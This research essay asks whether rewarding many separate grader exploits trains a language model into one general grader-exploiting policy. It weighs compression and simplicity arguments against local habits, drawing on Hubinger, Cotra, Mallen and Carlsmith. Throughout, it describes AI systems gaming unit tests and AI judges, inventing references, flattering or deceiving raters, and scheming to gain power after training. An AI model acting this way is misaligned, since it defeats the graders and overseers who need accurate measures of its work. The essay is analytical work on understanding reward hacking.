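# Does rewarding many separate exploits produce one general grader-exploiting policy?

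## Exploits, graders and the policies that could produce them

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score without doing the task its designers intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a standard example from a boat-racing game, in which the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the race track. Language models also do this, most visibly on programming tasks, where the score often comes from an automatic test that a model can pass without solving the problem.

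Developers train a single language model on many kinds of task. If the scoring is faulty in a different way on several of them, training rewards the model for several unrelated tricks. The model could store these tricks separately, each tied to the kind of task where it earned reward, or it could learn one general policy that looks for the weak point in whatever is scoring it. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given the model's input.) The argument for the general policy is that one search procedure may take fewer bits to encode than a long list of tricks. The argument against it is that reward strengthens habits in the situations where they earned it, and these habits, which some researchers call shards, may stay confined to those situations.

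### The training step

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update to the network's weights makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets an "advantage" that compares it with the rest of the group:

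$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the entire response and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. One attempt solves the problem, another passes by a trick, and two fail. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the honest solution and the trick are reinforced equally. If the trick is easier to produce than the solution, it will make up a growing share of the passing attempts. Once every attempt in a group passes by the trick, every advantage is zero, so nothing in the score moves the model back towards honest work.

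### Terms

A *grader* is whatever assigns the score, in training or in testing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main kinds. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. An AI judge is a language model that scores responses in place of people. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. Unit tests, for example, run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. Each kind leaves something out. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to favour length, and padding an answer raises its score. AI judges have blind spots of their own. Unit tests check the code's output but not how the code produced it.

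Sources disagree somewhat about the last kind. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from deterministic checkers, including unit tests, as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that such checks are narrow and that an agent with access to the files may rewrite the tests. Both can be right about different set-ups. A test suite is hard to cheat when it is thorough and the model can't access it, but giving the same verdict every time doesn't protect a suite that checks too little.

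An *exploit* is a way to score well with a particular grader without doing the intended task. A *hackable environment* is a training task whose grader rewards at least one exploit. A model trained in a hackable environment may not learn to exploit it, because training can't reinforce an exploit that never appears among the sampled attempts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, suggests that for this reason many current models probably finish training without learning some of the hacks that would have been rewarded.

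*Reward hacking* means using exploits, whatever the model's reason. The term should leave the reason open because the reason matters a great deal for what follows. Capability also differs from propensity. A model may be able to cheat a grader when told to (capability) but hardly ever do so unasked (propensity). The two accounts of what training produces are mainly about propensity.

### One model, three faulty graders

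Suppose a developer trains one model on three hackable environments.

- Coding tasks with weak tests. The tests cover only a few inputs, and code that handles those inputs and nothing else gets full marks.
- Questions scored by an AI judge. The judge gives higher scores to answers that agree with the opinion the questioner has expressed, whether or not the opinion is correct.
- A game with a faulty score counter. The counter adds points for a minor event that has nothing to do with winning, and the event can recur without limit.

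Suppose also that training runs long enough for the model to find all three exploits and use them every time. At least four different policies would produce this behavior.

The first possibility is a set of **local exploits**, unconnected habits that are learned separately and triggered by features of the environments where they were rewarded. A test file in view triggers code written to the tests, a stated opinion triggers agreement, and the look of the game triggers repetition of the rewarded event. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives a possible real-world example in which a model learns always to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, without any wider drive towards reward. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the extreme case, a look-up table of good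 actions for every training environment, which would earn high reward without representing reward anywhere. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a related category, the kludge, which is a bundle of separate motivations that together earn the maximum reward. They think it plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward function, in which case one motivation per function would be enough.

A model with a **toolkit** has a limited stock of reusable exploits and tends to try them even on tasks that look nothing like the original ones. It might write code just to pass the visible checks, in any programming language, or flatter any reader who seems to be grading it. But it has no procedure for finding new kinds of flaws.

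A **general grader-exploiting policy** does have such a procedure. For any task, it works out how the scoring works, compares that with what the task requires, and exploits the difference. It doesn't need to store the three exploits above separately, because the same search finds each of them afresh. Wang and colleagues describe a shift from local shortcuts towards "portable proxy optimization" that persists when the task or evaluator changes. Their phrase covers both a toolkit and a general search, and the evidence is hard to interpret largely because both would transfer to some extent.

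Last, the model could be a **reward-seeker**, which chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* defines the classic form as wanting high reward on the current episode, meaning the attempt the model is now making. Such a model hacks or does the task depending on which it expects to be rewarded more. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They also note that a model might want reward for its own sake, or might want to get through training unmodified so that it can pursue some other goal later. These two motives look alike while a grader is present.

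A real model can mix these pure types. Højmark and colleagues expect that a model could rely on simple habits for pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on long programming tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs.

### A fourth task

Suppose the model is asked to write a short summary of the research on some question, a task it has never trained on. A script scores the summary by counting its references, without checking that they exist. The table shows what each policy should do on this task and on two other unseen tasks. In the first, a careful human reader adds a bonus for accuracy that is worth more than the script's maximum score, and invented references forfeit the bonus. The second is a coding task with weak tests in an unfamiliar programming language.

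| Policy | Script counts references | Same script, larger bonus for accuracy | New language, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local exploits | Writes the summary | Writes the summary | Hacks if the task looks enough like the old ones |
| Toolkit | May try old tricks, which mostly do not fit | May try old tricks, which mostly do not fit | Hacks |
| General grader-exploiting policy | Invents references | Invents references | Hacks |
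| Reward-seeker | Invents references | Writes an accurate summary | Hacks |

The new coding task is the easiest of the three to build and the least informative. All four policies may hack it, so a model that cheats on a new set of programming problems shows only that its cheating is not tied to the exact training problems. The reference-counting script is more informative because it requires an exploit that the model did not learn in any of the three training environments. Even there, the general policy and the reward-seeker act alike, and they differ only when honest work earns more reward than exploiting the flaw. Højmark and colleagues base their measurement on a version of this idea. They change what a model believes the grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

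The table assumes that a model with the general policy is skilled enough to notice what the script counts. A weaker model might have the same policy, look for the flaw, miss it and hand in an ordinary summary. An observer would then see honest work and could wrongly conclude that the model had learned only local exploits.

### Why the training score cannot settle it

On the three training environments, all four policies take the same actions and collect the same reward, so no average or learning target computed from those final scores can rank one above another. Adding clean environments, where the grader rewards only the intended task, does little to distinguish them, because each policy could still do the task when no exploit is available. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay by Mallen and Shlegeris, likewise observes that all motivations that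 earn maximal reward produce the same behaviour in training but can lead to radically different behaviour afterwards.

Something other than the final score must then determine which policy training produces. It could be which policy the network can represent most compactly, which one the model finds first, or which one gains reward faster during training. In the last case, the course of a training run may contain evidence that is missing from its end point. Real runs also stop well short of maximal reward, so a policy can survive without being the best available.

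Formal work on hackability stays on the near side of this question. Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions, which one can think of as the true reward $R_1$ (what the designers want) and the proxy $R_2$ (what the grader pays for). Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

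$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if one policy scores higher on the proxy and another scores higher on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and 2, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders.

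A pair of rewards is hackable under this definition if a bad trade exists anywhere in the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues explicitly make no assumptions about the path optimisation takes through the space of policies because, they say, optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood. They also prove that when the set includes every policy that may randomise its actions, a pair is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. The label "hackable" therefore applies very widely and does not predict which policy training will find. It also cannot distinguish the four candidates. A policy in this framework is just a mapping from situations to action probabilities, so two mechanisms that act identically throughout an environment count as one policy with one pair of scores. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition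 of Catastrophic Performance* that existing results on misspecified rewards also typically do not separate merely suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones.

### What hangs on the answer

Suppose the developer discovers that the coding tests are weak, writes better ones and trains again. If the model had learned local exploits, the new training should weaken the coding exploit, because it no longer earns reward. The other two exploits would each need a separate fix, so the developer might have many fixes to make, but a finite number. A toolkit is harder to remove, because a trick that no longer earns reward on coding tasks may still earn it on other tasks.

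If the model has learned a general grader-exploiting policy, the repair removes one exploit but doesn't stop the model searching for others, and training keeps rewarding that search wherever a flaw remains. If the model is a reward-seeker, the repair appears to succeed completely, because honest code now earns the reward and the model writes it. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against bad behaviour may in such a case only update the model's beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. When a reward-seeker correctly predicts what its graders will reward, it shows no bad behaviour for training to penalise.

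Wang and colleagues call addressing exploits one at a time "whack-a-mole" and judge it unsustainable because new ways of exploiting a proxy appear so quickly. This is a reasonable concern about workload under any of the four policies. The stronger claim that repairs can never catch up would depend on the model being able to produce new exploits by itself, which is the question at issue.

The answer also affects what to expect from a model in settings it was not trained on. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent reward-seeker has reason to pursue reward by new and creative means as they become available, while a model that hacks only because of a bundle of motivations tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out highly unprecedented strategies competently. The second kind of model could still be unsafe. Mallen and Shlegeris stress that its behaviour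 after training depends drastically on which motivations it has, and a developer cannot tell which those are just from knowing that it scored well in training.

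## The compression argument and where it can fail

Where a list of local exploits and a general grader-exploiting policy earn the same reward in training, the compression argument predicts that the shorter of the two will win:

1. Training rewards a model for many different exploits.
2. One policy, which examines whatever grader it faces and exploits the flaws it finds, would produce all of them.
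3. That policy takes fewer bits to write down than a list of the separate exploits.
4. When several policies earn the same reward, training tends to reach the one with the shorter description.
5. So, as exploits multiply, training tends to reach the general policy.

A policy's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in some fixed code. A list of exploits gets longer with each one added, while the length of a search procedure is mostly fixed, so the argument gets stronger as the number of exploits grows. "Shorter" here only means fewer bits in that code, and what makes a policy simple for a neural network is a separate question.

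### Where the argument comes from

The idea that a search procedure can be a compressed way to represent many solutions comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, and they ask when training would produce such a network. In one of their examples, a list of every turn on the way out of a long, complicated maze takes a long description, but a procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If training selects for short programs, it might produce a network that can solve all mazes even though the training environment contained only one. They expect the effect to be strongest where tasks vary in detail but share high-level features, as chess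 positions do. A classifier trained on random noise would probably not benefit, since noise has no pattern that a shorter rule could capture.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument about how training effort is best spent. Suppose there are $N$ environments, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training can apply $P$ bits of optimisation in total, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can itself apply $x$ bits of optimisation to whatever task it meets uses up $f(x)$ of that budget, and training spreads the remainder over the $N$ environments. Each environment then receives

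$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this sum largest. To see how it behaves, take $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, which are invented values. With 20 environments the best $x$ is 10, and each environment receives 505 bits, against 500 with no learned search at all. With 200 environments the best $x$ is 100, and each receives 100 bits against 50. Search barely helps when there are few environments, and it doubles the total when there are many.

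Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For reward hacking, the most doubtful assumption is that every environment needs a completely distinct policy. Writing code that satisfies only the visible tests works on many programming tasks, so a thousand such tasks may count as one environment in the model.

The maze example doesn't involve graders, and a learned search could just as well be a search for honest solutions. Ajeya Cotra makes the link to graders in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains one very capable model on a wide range of tasks, using human feedback and automatic scores. The model understands its training process well, including its raters' psychology. Cotra argues that training would push such a model to "play the training game",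 making its behaviour look as good as possible to the raters and knowingly disregarding their intentions wherever these conflict with reward. For instance, agreeing with raters' false beliefs earns more reward than correcting them. Honesty could earn as much reward as this strategy only if training contained no situation in which the model could tell that deception would earn more. Cotra argues that with even a few such situations, the best overall strategy is to play the training game and keep looking for more of them.

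This argument shows only that a policy that is always honest earns less reward than Cotra's watchful policy. A policy that is honest except in a memorised set of situations where cheating increases reward would earn the same reward as the watchful policy on the training tasks. We therefore need a consideration other than reward to choose between them, and compression is one candidate.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to how broad goals are. A goal with fewer restrictions, such as "follow instructions", may be simpler to represent than one with more, such as "follow instructions in English". If so, a bias towards simplicity would favour goals that apply in many contexts. They mention InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

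The most recent version of the argument is in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay by Alex Mallen. A fitness-seeker is a model that aims to be selected by training, or aims at something causally close to selection, such as reward. Mallen argues that fitness-seekers are simple in a sense because they have "a single goal that applies across all contexts". He suggests that training might favour such a goal for several reasons, including Occam's razor, regularisation (which penalises complexity during training), and the fact that a widely applicable pattern of thought gets reinforced in more circumstances. The last reason doesn't depend on how short the pattern is, since a fairly long procedure that helps on every task could gain strength faster than a short one that helps on a few.

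### A worked count

This example uses made-up figures to show how the number of environments affects the compression argument. Nobody has measured the corresponding quantities in a real network. Let $N$ be the number of hackable environments, and suppose that all three policies below exploit every one of them.

- Local exploits cost 40 bits each, for a total of $40N$.
- A toolkit costs $200 + 12N$ bits. The 200 could be five reusable exploits at 40 bits each. The 12 bits per environment would cover the choice among the five (a little over 2 bits) and the details of the particular grader.
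- A general grader-exploiting policy costs $300 + 10N$ bits. The 300 pays for the search procedure. The policy has no need to store which exploit to use, but it still stores 10 bits of detail about each environment.

| Hackable environments | Local exploits | Toolkit | General policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 260 | 350 |
| 7 | 280 | 284 | 370 |
| 8 | 320 | 296 | 380 |
| 20 | 800 | 440 | 500 |
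| 50 | 2,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |

In this example, local exploits are shortest for up to 7 environments, and the toolkit is shortest for 8 to 49. The toolkit and the general policy tie at 50, and the general policy is shortest beyond that, so the critical diversity is 50.

Compared only with the list of local exploits, the general policy becomes the shorter option after just 10 environments. Leaving out the toolkit therefore makes the general policy seem to become the shortest option much sooner than it does. Most of the saving comes from reusing exploits, which a toolkit also does. At 100 environments, the general policy is about two-thirds shorter than the list but only 7% shorter than the toolkit, so a weak preference for short policies might barely favor it over the toolkit.

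The crossover is also very sensitive to how much detail the general policy must still store. If it needs 11 bits per environment instead of 10, it becomes shorter than the toolkit at 100 environments instead of 50. At 11.5 bits the crossover is at 200. At 12 bits there is no crossover, because the general policy is 100 bits longer than the toolkit for any number of environments. The general policy can store more detail than this and still become shorter than the list of local exploits. With 38 bits per environment it does so at 150 environments, but with 40 bits it never does.

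### How varied the exploits are

The toolkit in the example has five fixed exploits, so it covers every environment only if there are no more than five kinds of flaw. Suppose instead that every twentieth environment has a new kind of flaw, and that each new exploit takes 40 bits to describe. The toolkit then grows by another 2 bits per environment on average, to $200 + 14N$, and the general policy is shorter beyond 25 environments. If every fifth environment has a new kind of flaw, the crossover falls to 10. The argument therefore depends less on the number of hackable environments than on how many different kinds of exploit they reward.

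Faulty graders are probably common. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative forum post from 2026, gives two examples from benchmarks, which are used for testing rather than training. Epoch AI, which maintains a set of hard mathematics questions called FrontierMath, found errors in about a third of the official solutions, even though expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited had tests for functions the description never mentioned. If a company trained a model on tasks like these, correct work would often fail, and an exploit could be the only way to score. The post also quotes Sara Price of Anthropic as saying that the company has defended against reward hacks mainly by strengthening its environments, and it suggests that the proportion of faulty environments is probably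 falling.

Neither example shows that the flaws are varied. A wrong answer key and an undisclosed test both reward finding out what the grader will accept and supplying it. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward function, which is another reason to doubt that the flaws are varied.

The mechanism that Ngo and colleagues describe even seems to depend on consistent errors rather than varied ones. They argue that if rewards are wrong in the same ways across many tasks, training reinforces a goal that matches the error. For example, if raters regularly score answers according to their own false beliefs, a model may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible. This goal could cause serious harm and applies wherever people do the rating, but it is a single exploit, and a model that has it may still be unable to find a flaw in a unit test. Consistent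 errors therefore favour a small set of exploits, and the case for a general search for flaws is stronger when graders fail in many unrelated ways.

### Whether one search can find them all

A maze solver that can see the maze doesn't need to store a list of turns, but a model in training often can't see its grader. If the model has the test file for a programming task, it may be able to work out what the tests miss. But if a hidden AI judge gives higher scores to answers with a certain layout, nothing in the task reveals this, and the model can learn it only through many rounds of reward. The network then has to store what it has learned about that judge, even if it also has a search procedure.

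The general policy can leave out most of the 10 bits of detail in the worked example if a capable reader could infer the flaw from the task. If the flaw is an arbitrary quirk, the policy has to memorise it, as any other policy would, and the saving disappears. Such quirks resemble the random noise in Hubinger and colleagues' example.

The compression argument also depends on the model's ability, and is more plausible for strong models than for weak ones, even when they train on identical environments. A weak model using a general search would miss some flaws that a learned local exploit uses every time, so the general search would earn less reward than the local exploits. Stronger models can infer more from the task itself, so they should need to store less detail.

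A policy can also exploit many graders without having a general goal. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues consider a model that hacks only where it predicts that supervisors won't notice. They write that the model only has to detect that different parts of training reward different behaviour, which doesn't necessarily require planning or broad goals. Sophisticated hacking across a wide range of training tasks is therefore weak evidence that a single search produces it.

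### Whether the general goal pays for itself

A forum reply to *Fitness-Seekers* questions how much of a model's policy the goal of getting reward would compress. If the model only concludes from this goal that it should do well on its tests, the goal replaces an instruction that is already short, and the goal itself could easily be longer. The hard part of the policy is knowing how to do well on each test, and wanting reward alone doesn't help with that. If the best policy is just as hard to learn with the goal as without it, the commenter sees no special reason to expect a model to develop the goal. The commenter offers the point tentatively and allows that the case for compression would be stronger if the goal also helped the model do well.

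Suppose the goal takes 50 bits to store and replaces an instruction that takes 20, so the network needs 30 more bits. If having the goal also saves 2 bits of stored detail in each environment, the savings offset those 30 bits after 15 environments.

The best answer to the objection is that reasoning about the grader does provide a saving of this kind, because it is also a way to find exploits. Working out how a task is scored is the first step towards finding the flaw in the scoring. Cotra makes a related point in the appendices to her essay. When training is very diverse and includes many tricky episodes, a model is less likely to be able to memorise simple rules of thumb that cover every case. She argues that reasoning about how to maximise reward in the current episode probably works better, and that its advantage grows the more often the model meets situations unlike anything it has seen.

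That is a judgement, not an experimental result, and it holds only to the extent that training keeps giving the model graders it hasn't seen before. If training keeps reusing the same environments, or adds new ones that closely resemble them, a memorised exploit works as well as investigating the grader afresh and takes less time.

In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen notes that a model need not reason explicitly about how to earn the most each time it acts, because it can cache most of that reasoning. This makes fitness-seeking a more plausible description of how a model behaves, but it also makes the saving from compression smaller still. A network with the general goal and a large cache has to store both the goal and something much like the list of separate exploits, and the compression argument gives no reason to expect that combination.

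Pretraining further complicates the comparison of description lengths, because a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts. Cotra points out in the appendices that a model may by then understand the concept of reward well, from reading papers about reinforcement learning, and might adopt the policy of maximising reward almost at once. If the network already contains most of a search procedure, the only bits that count are those needed to switch it on, which could be far fewer than 300. But pretraining also reduces the bits needed for the separate exploits, since the model has read about flattery and about programs that pass tests without solving the problem. The compression argument cannot be used to determine which policy gains more from pretraining.

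### Why the short policy should be an exploiting one

Most training environments presumably reward honest work, but this doesn't weaken the compression argument as long as a model loses nothing by looking for flaws where there are none. The obvious competitor to the general policy is "do the task, with exceptions", which is the same policy as the list of local exploits. Every candidate policy has to be able to do the tasks, because clean environments reward nothing else. If that ability takes $H$ bits to describe, the full description lengths in the worked example are $H + 40N$, $H + 200 + 12N$ and $H + 300 + 10N$. $H$ is the same in all three, so adding clean environments doesn't change their ranking by length.

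However, a policy needs an exception only where honest work gets less reward than the exploit. Suppose there are 60 hackable environments and the model can get full marks honestly in 55 of them. It loses no reward by doing the task in those 55, so the policy doesn't need to store anything about their flaws. Listing the five remaining exceptions takes 200 bits beyond $H$, compared with 260 for the toolkit and 350 for the general policy. If all 60 environments required an exploit, the general policy would be the shortest, at 900 bits compared with 920 for the toolkit and 2,400 for the list. Premise 1 in its usual form, that training rewards many exploits, is therefore too weak. The argument needs many different environments in which honest work gets less reward than an exploit.

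Many training tasks may favor exploits over honest work. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* points to research suggesting that the most useful training tasks are ones a model will probably fail on a single attempt but solve at least once in 64 attempts, and it reports that companies try to buy environments of this difficulty. Honest attempts mostly fail on such tasks, and always fail when the answer key is wrong, so a reliable exploit has a large advantage.

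Cotra considers the view that honesty is simpler than deception, since a deceptive model has to maintain one set of beliefs and present another. She grants that this might make training favor honesty if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception. But she expects it to earn significantly less, because human raters have large blind spots, and she doubts that a modest gain in simplicity could make up the difference. Her reply is persuasive against a policy of perfect honesty, but less so against honesty with a few exceptions, since the exceptions recover the lost reward.

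Ngo and colleagues describe a policy close to this mixed one, but with a misaligned goal. They expect policies to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, and they add in an endnote that the correlation need not be perfect. A policy might learn a misaligned goal together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it isn't rewarded. Likewise, if doing the task as intended earns the most reward in 95% of environments, a policy could learn that goal and add narrow exceptions for the rest. "Get the highest score" has the advantage of needing no exceptions, but whether that justifies the search depends on how many exceptions the honest policy would need.

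Developers can reduce that number without repairing any graders. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable on the task at hand. A model that exploits the grader is then following its instructions, so "follow instructions" covers both hackable and clean environments without exceptions. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions this technique as one reason fitness-seekers are far from certain to emerge, since it can let a model with aligned motivations earn close to the maximum reward too.

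Short policies of other kinds might also produce widespread hacking. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests "never stop, no matter what". If a model trained in many environments with no simulated user to tell that it was stuck, giving up there would never earn reward, but persisting sometimes would. The author believes that simulated users, where they exist, are sometimes sloppy and rarely consistent across environments, so persistence may still be the most dependable general rule. The author admits to having no direct evidence about how well companies simulate users. A model that has learned to persist at all costs will try illegitimate methods once it runs out of legitimate ones, and as it grows more capable it will be able to use smaller holes in the grader. Such a rule is short and covers many exploits without the model having any interest in graders as such. A persistent model should hack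 mainly on tasks it can't solve, whereas a general grader-exploiting policy would exploit flaws even in easy ones.

### Getting from shorter to learned

Even if the general policy is the shortest, training has to be able to reach it. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, makes many small changes, most of which improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call a policy reachable if a path of roughly steady improvements leads to it. They warn that search algorithms may be hard to reach, because a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it brings any benefit. Local exploits don't have this problem, because each one earns reward as soon as the model happens to try it, whatever else the network has learned.

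If a network has already learned all the local exploits, reward on those environments creates no further pressure to change. It would switch to the general policy only if a bias towards simplicity were strong enough to reorganise a network that already scores well, or if it met new environments in which the old exploits fail. A toolkit could be an intermediate step, since each reusable exploit earns some reward of its own. Pretraining may also have already supplied much of the search, which would make the gap smaller than Hubinger and colleagues had in mind in 2019.

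Running time also matters, because a search takes more computation at each use than a stored answer. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that penalising description length favours learned search, while penalising running time disfavours it. They add that a model that can save intermediate results has less difficulty with long computations. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer can do this, so a search through possible flaws is practical for them. A developer who penalises long reasoning favours exploits that the model can apply without reasoning first.

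Lessons from early training might also last. Cotra discusses the possibility that a model penalised for clumsy tricks early in training acquires a general aversion to clever hacks, much as children who learn not to steal mostly keep to it as adults. She finds this unconvincing because early training could instil many other attitudes, and she doubts that an aversion would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. Her reply assumes that those rewards remain frequent. If exploits were rare and scattered, training would do much less to weaken an early aversion.

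### Which general policy

Even if all the premises hold and training favours a single goal that applies everywhere, several different goals would qualify. *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between a model that wants reward on the current episode, one that wants the highest return on each action, and one that wants to influence how the developer's AI behaves after training. A schemer has another goal, such as long-term power, and performs well in training to reach a position where it can pursue that goal. Each of these models has one goal for all contexts and would exploit graders when that serves its goal. The descriptions of these goals could be similar in length.

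Reward is little help in separating them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts how strongly training selects a motivation in two steps. One works out which actions the motivation would lead to, and then how much those actions increase its influence on the deployed model. Motivations that lead to the same actions come out equal. Sometimes they are bound to do so. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at time $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

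$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals that reward, so a model that optimizes for the return on its actions behaves exactly like one that optimizes for the reward on the episode.

Mallen gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs extra machinery to check whether good performance still serves its long-term goal, and to stop performing well if it doesn't. In training, good performance always serves that goal, so the part that would stop it never operates and may degrade. This reasoning is close to the compression argument, since both favour the policy with fewer parts. But Mallen notes that it doesn't settle every case. A model that seeks influence after training also has a disposition that training may leave unused,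 which is its readiness to gain influence by means other than a high training score. Evaluations before release may preserve that disposition, and they could also preserve a schemer's unused machinery.

Compression may even count against the general grader-exploiting policy in its pure form, which exploits a flaw even when honest work would earn more reward. That policy needs one rule for graders with flaws and another for graders without them, while "do whatever earns the most reward" covers both with a single rule. If training favours the shortest description, a reward-seeking policy may be the more likely result, and it would work honestly whenever it expected honest work to earn more.

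## Whether training favours simple policies

The compression argument works only if training favours the shorter of two policies that earn the same reward. The bit counts in the worked example came from an arbitrary code, but gradient descent adjusts numerical weights and does not use such a code. The premise therefore holds only if some form of simplicity affects which weights training reaches, and it supports the general grader-exploiting policy only if that policy is simpler in that sense.

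### What "simple" means

In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds many discussions of simplicity vague and separates several meanings of the word. One is the length of the program that would result from rewriting a neural network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal computer.

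A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for finding flaws in graders, the general policy would take one line. Theorists often ignore this because changing the language adds at most a constant to the length, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Carlsmith isn't sure when it is safe to ignore such constants. It wouldn't be safe in the worked example, where adding 100 bits to the general policy would move the point at which it becomes shorter than the toolkit from 50 environments to 100.

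Carlsmith often works instead with the number of parameters (adjustable weights) that the network uses to encode the algorithm. This number is hard to measure, but it doesn't depend on a choice of programming language, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

People also call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it is probable, which Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity" and warns against. If "simple" just means "likely to come out of training", then "training favours simple policies" is true by definition and can't be used to predict what training will produce. A related mistake is to assume that a policy is simple because it belongs to a large class. There may be many policies that exploit graders in general, which could make training likelier to find one of them, but this doesn't make any one of them simpler than a list of local exploits.

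### Reasons to expect a bias

The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling for expecting training to favour simple policies is that they should indirectly earn more reward. A network that encodes one skill in fewer parameters has more left for other skills. This argument applies only where capacity is scarce.

Another reason comes from networks that have had no training at all. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work on the functions that networks compute when their weights are random, and reports that simple functions turn up far more often than complex ones. In one of the results it describes, the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises, although the bias weakens in networks set up to behave chaotically. A theoretical result called the Levin bound seems to predict this. It states that the probability of drawing weights that implement a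 function $f$ satisfies

$$p(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + O(1)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $f$. Carlsmith, who has not studied the result in depth, suspects that it may be nearly empty. Given any probability distribution, one can write a code in which the probable outcomes have short names, and that would be trivial simplicity again. He gives more weight to experiments that measure complexity independently, by how well the function compresses, and still find that simple functions are more probable.

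Another argument that training favours simplicity is that networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data often still do well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical study, describes the usual explanation, which postulates an implicit bias towards simplicity that selects among the solutions that fit the data. This explanation works if patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that it applies less readily to a model's goals, because there is no true goal in the world for a simple guess to match.

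All of this makes some bias towards simple policies plausible, but it doesn't show how strong that bias is in a language model. The evidence from random weights is especially indirect, because reinforcement learning starts from a network that has been through long pretraining. It therefore matters which policy requires the smaller change to a model that already has a great deal of knowledge.

### The cost of pointing at a concept

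Carlsmith estimates how much of such a model's capacity a goal could take up. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes up at most about a million parameters. A goal that needed no such concept would save about a millionth of the network's capacity.

Even that overstates the saving, because a capable model will need concepts such as "honesty" and "reward" to understand the world and its own training, whatever its goal is. A goal then adds only the parameters needed to connect an existing concept to the part of the network that drives behaviour. Carlsmith, borrowing from Evan Hubinger, describes this connection as a pointer that amounts to "go for that", where "that" is a concept stored elsewhere in the network. The pointer needn't be longer for a complicated concept than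 for a simple one. In his example, "pleasure" may be a simpler concept than "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection, but once a model has both, it isn't obvious that aiming at one takes more parameters than aiming at the other.

To bound the difference, Carlsmith imagines a model with $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so an efficient code uses no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a goal with an address of average length takes at most 50 more parameters than the goal with the shortest possible address, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

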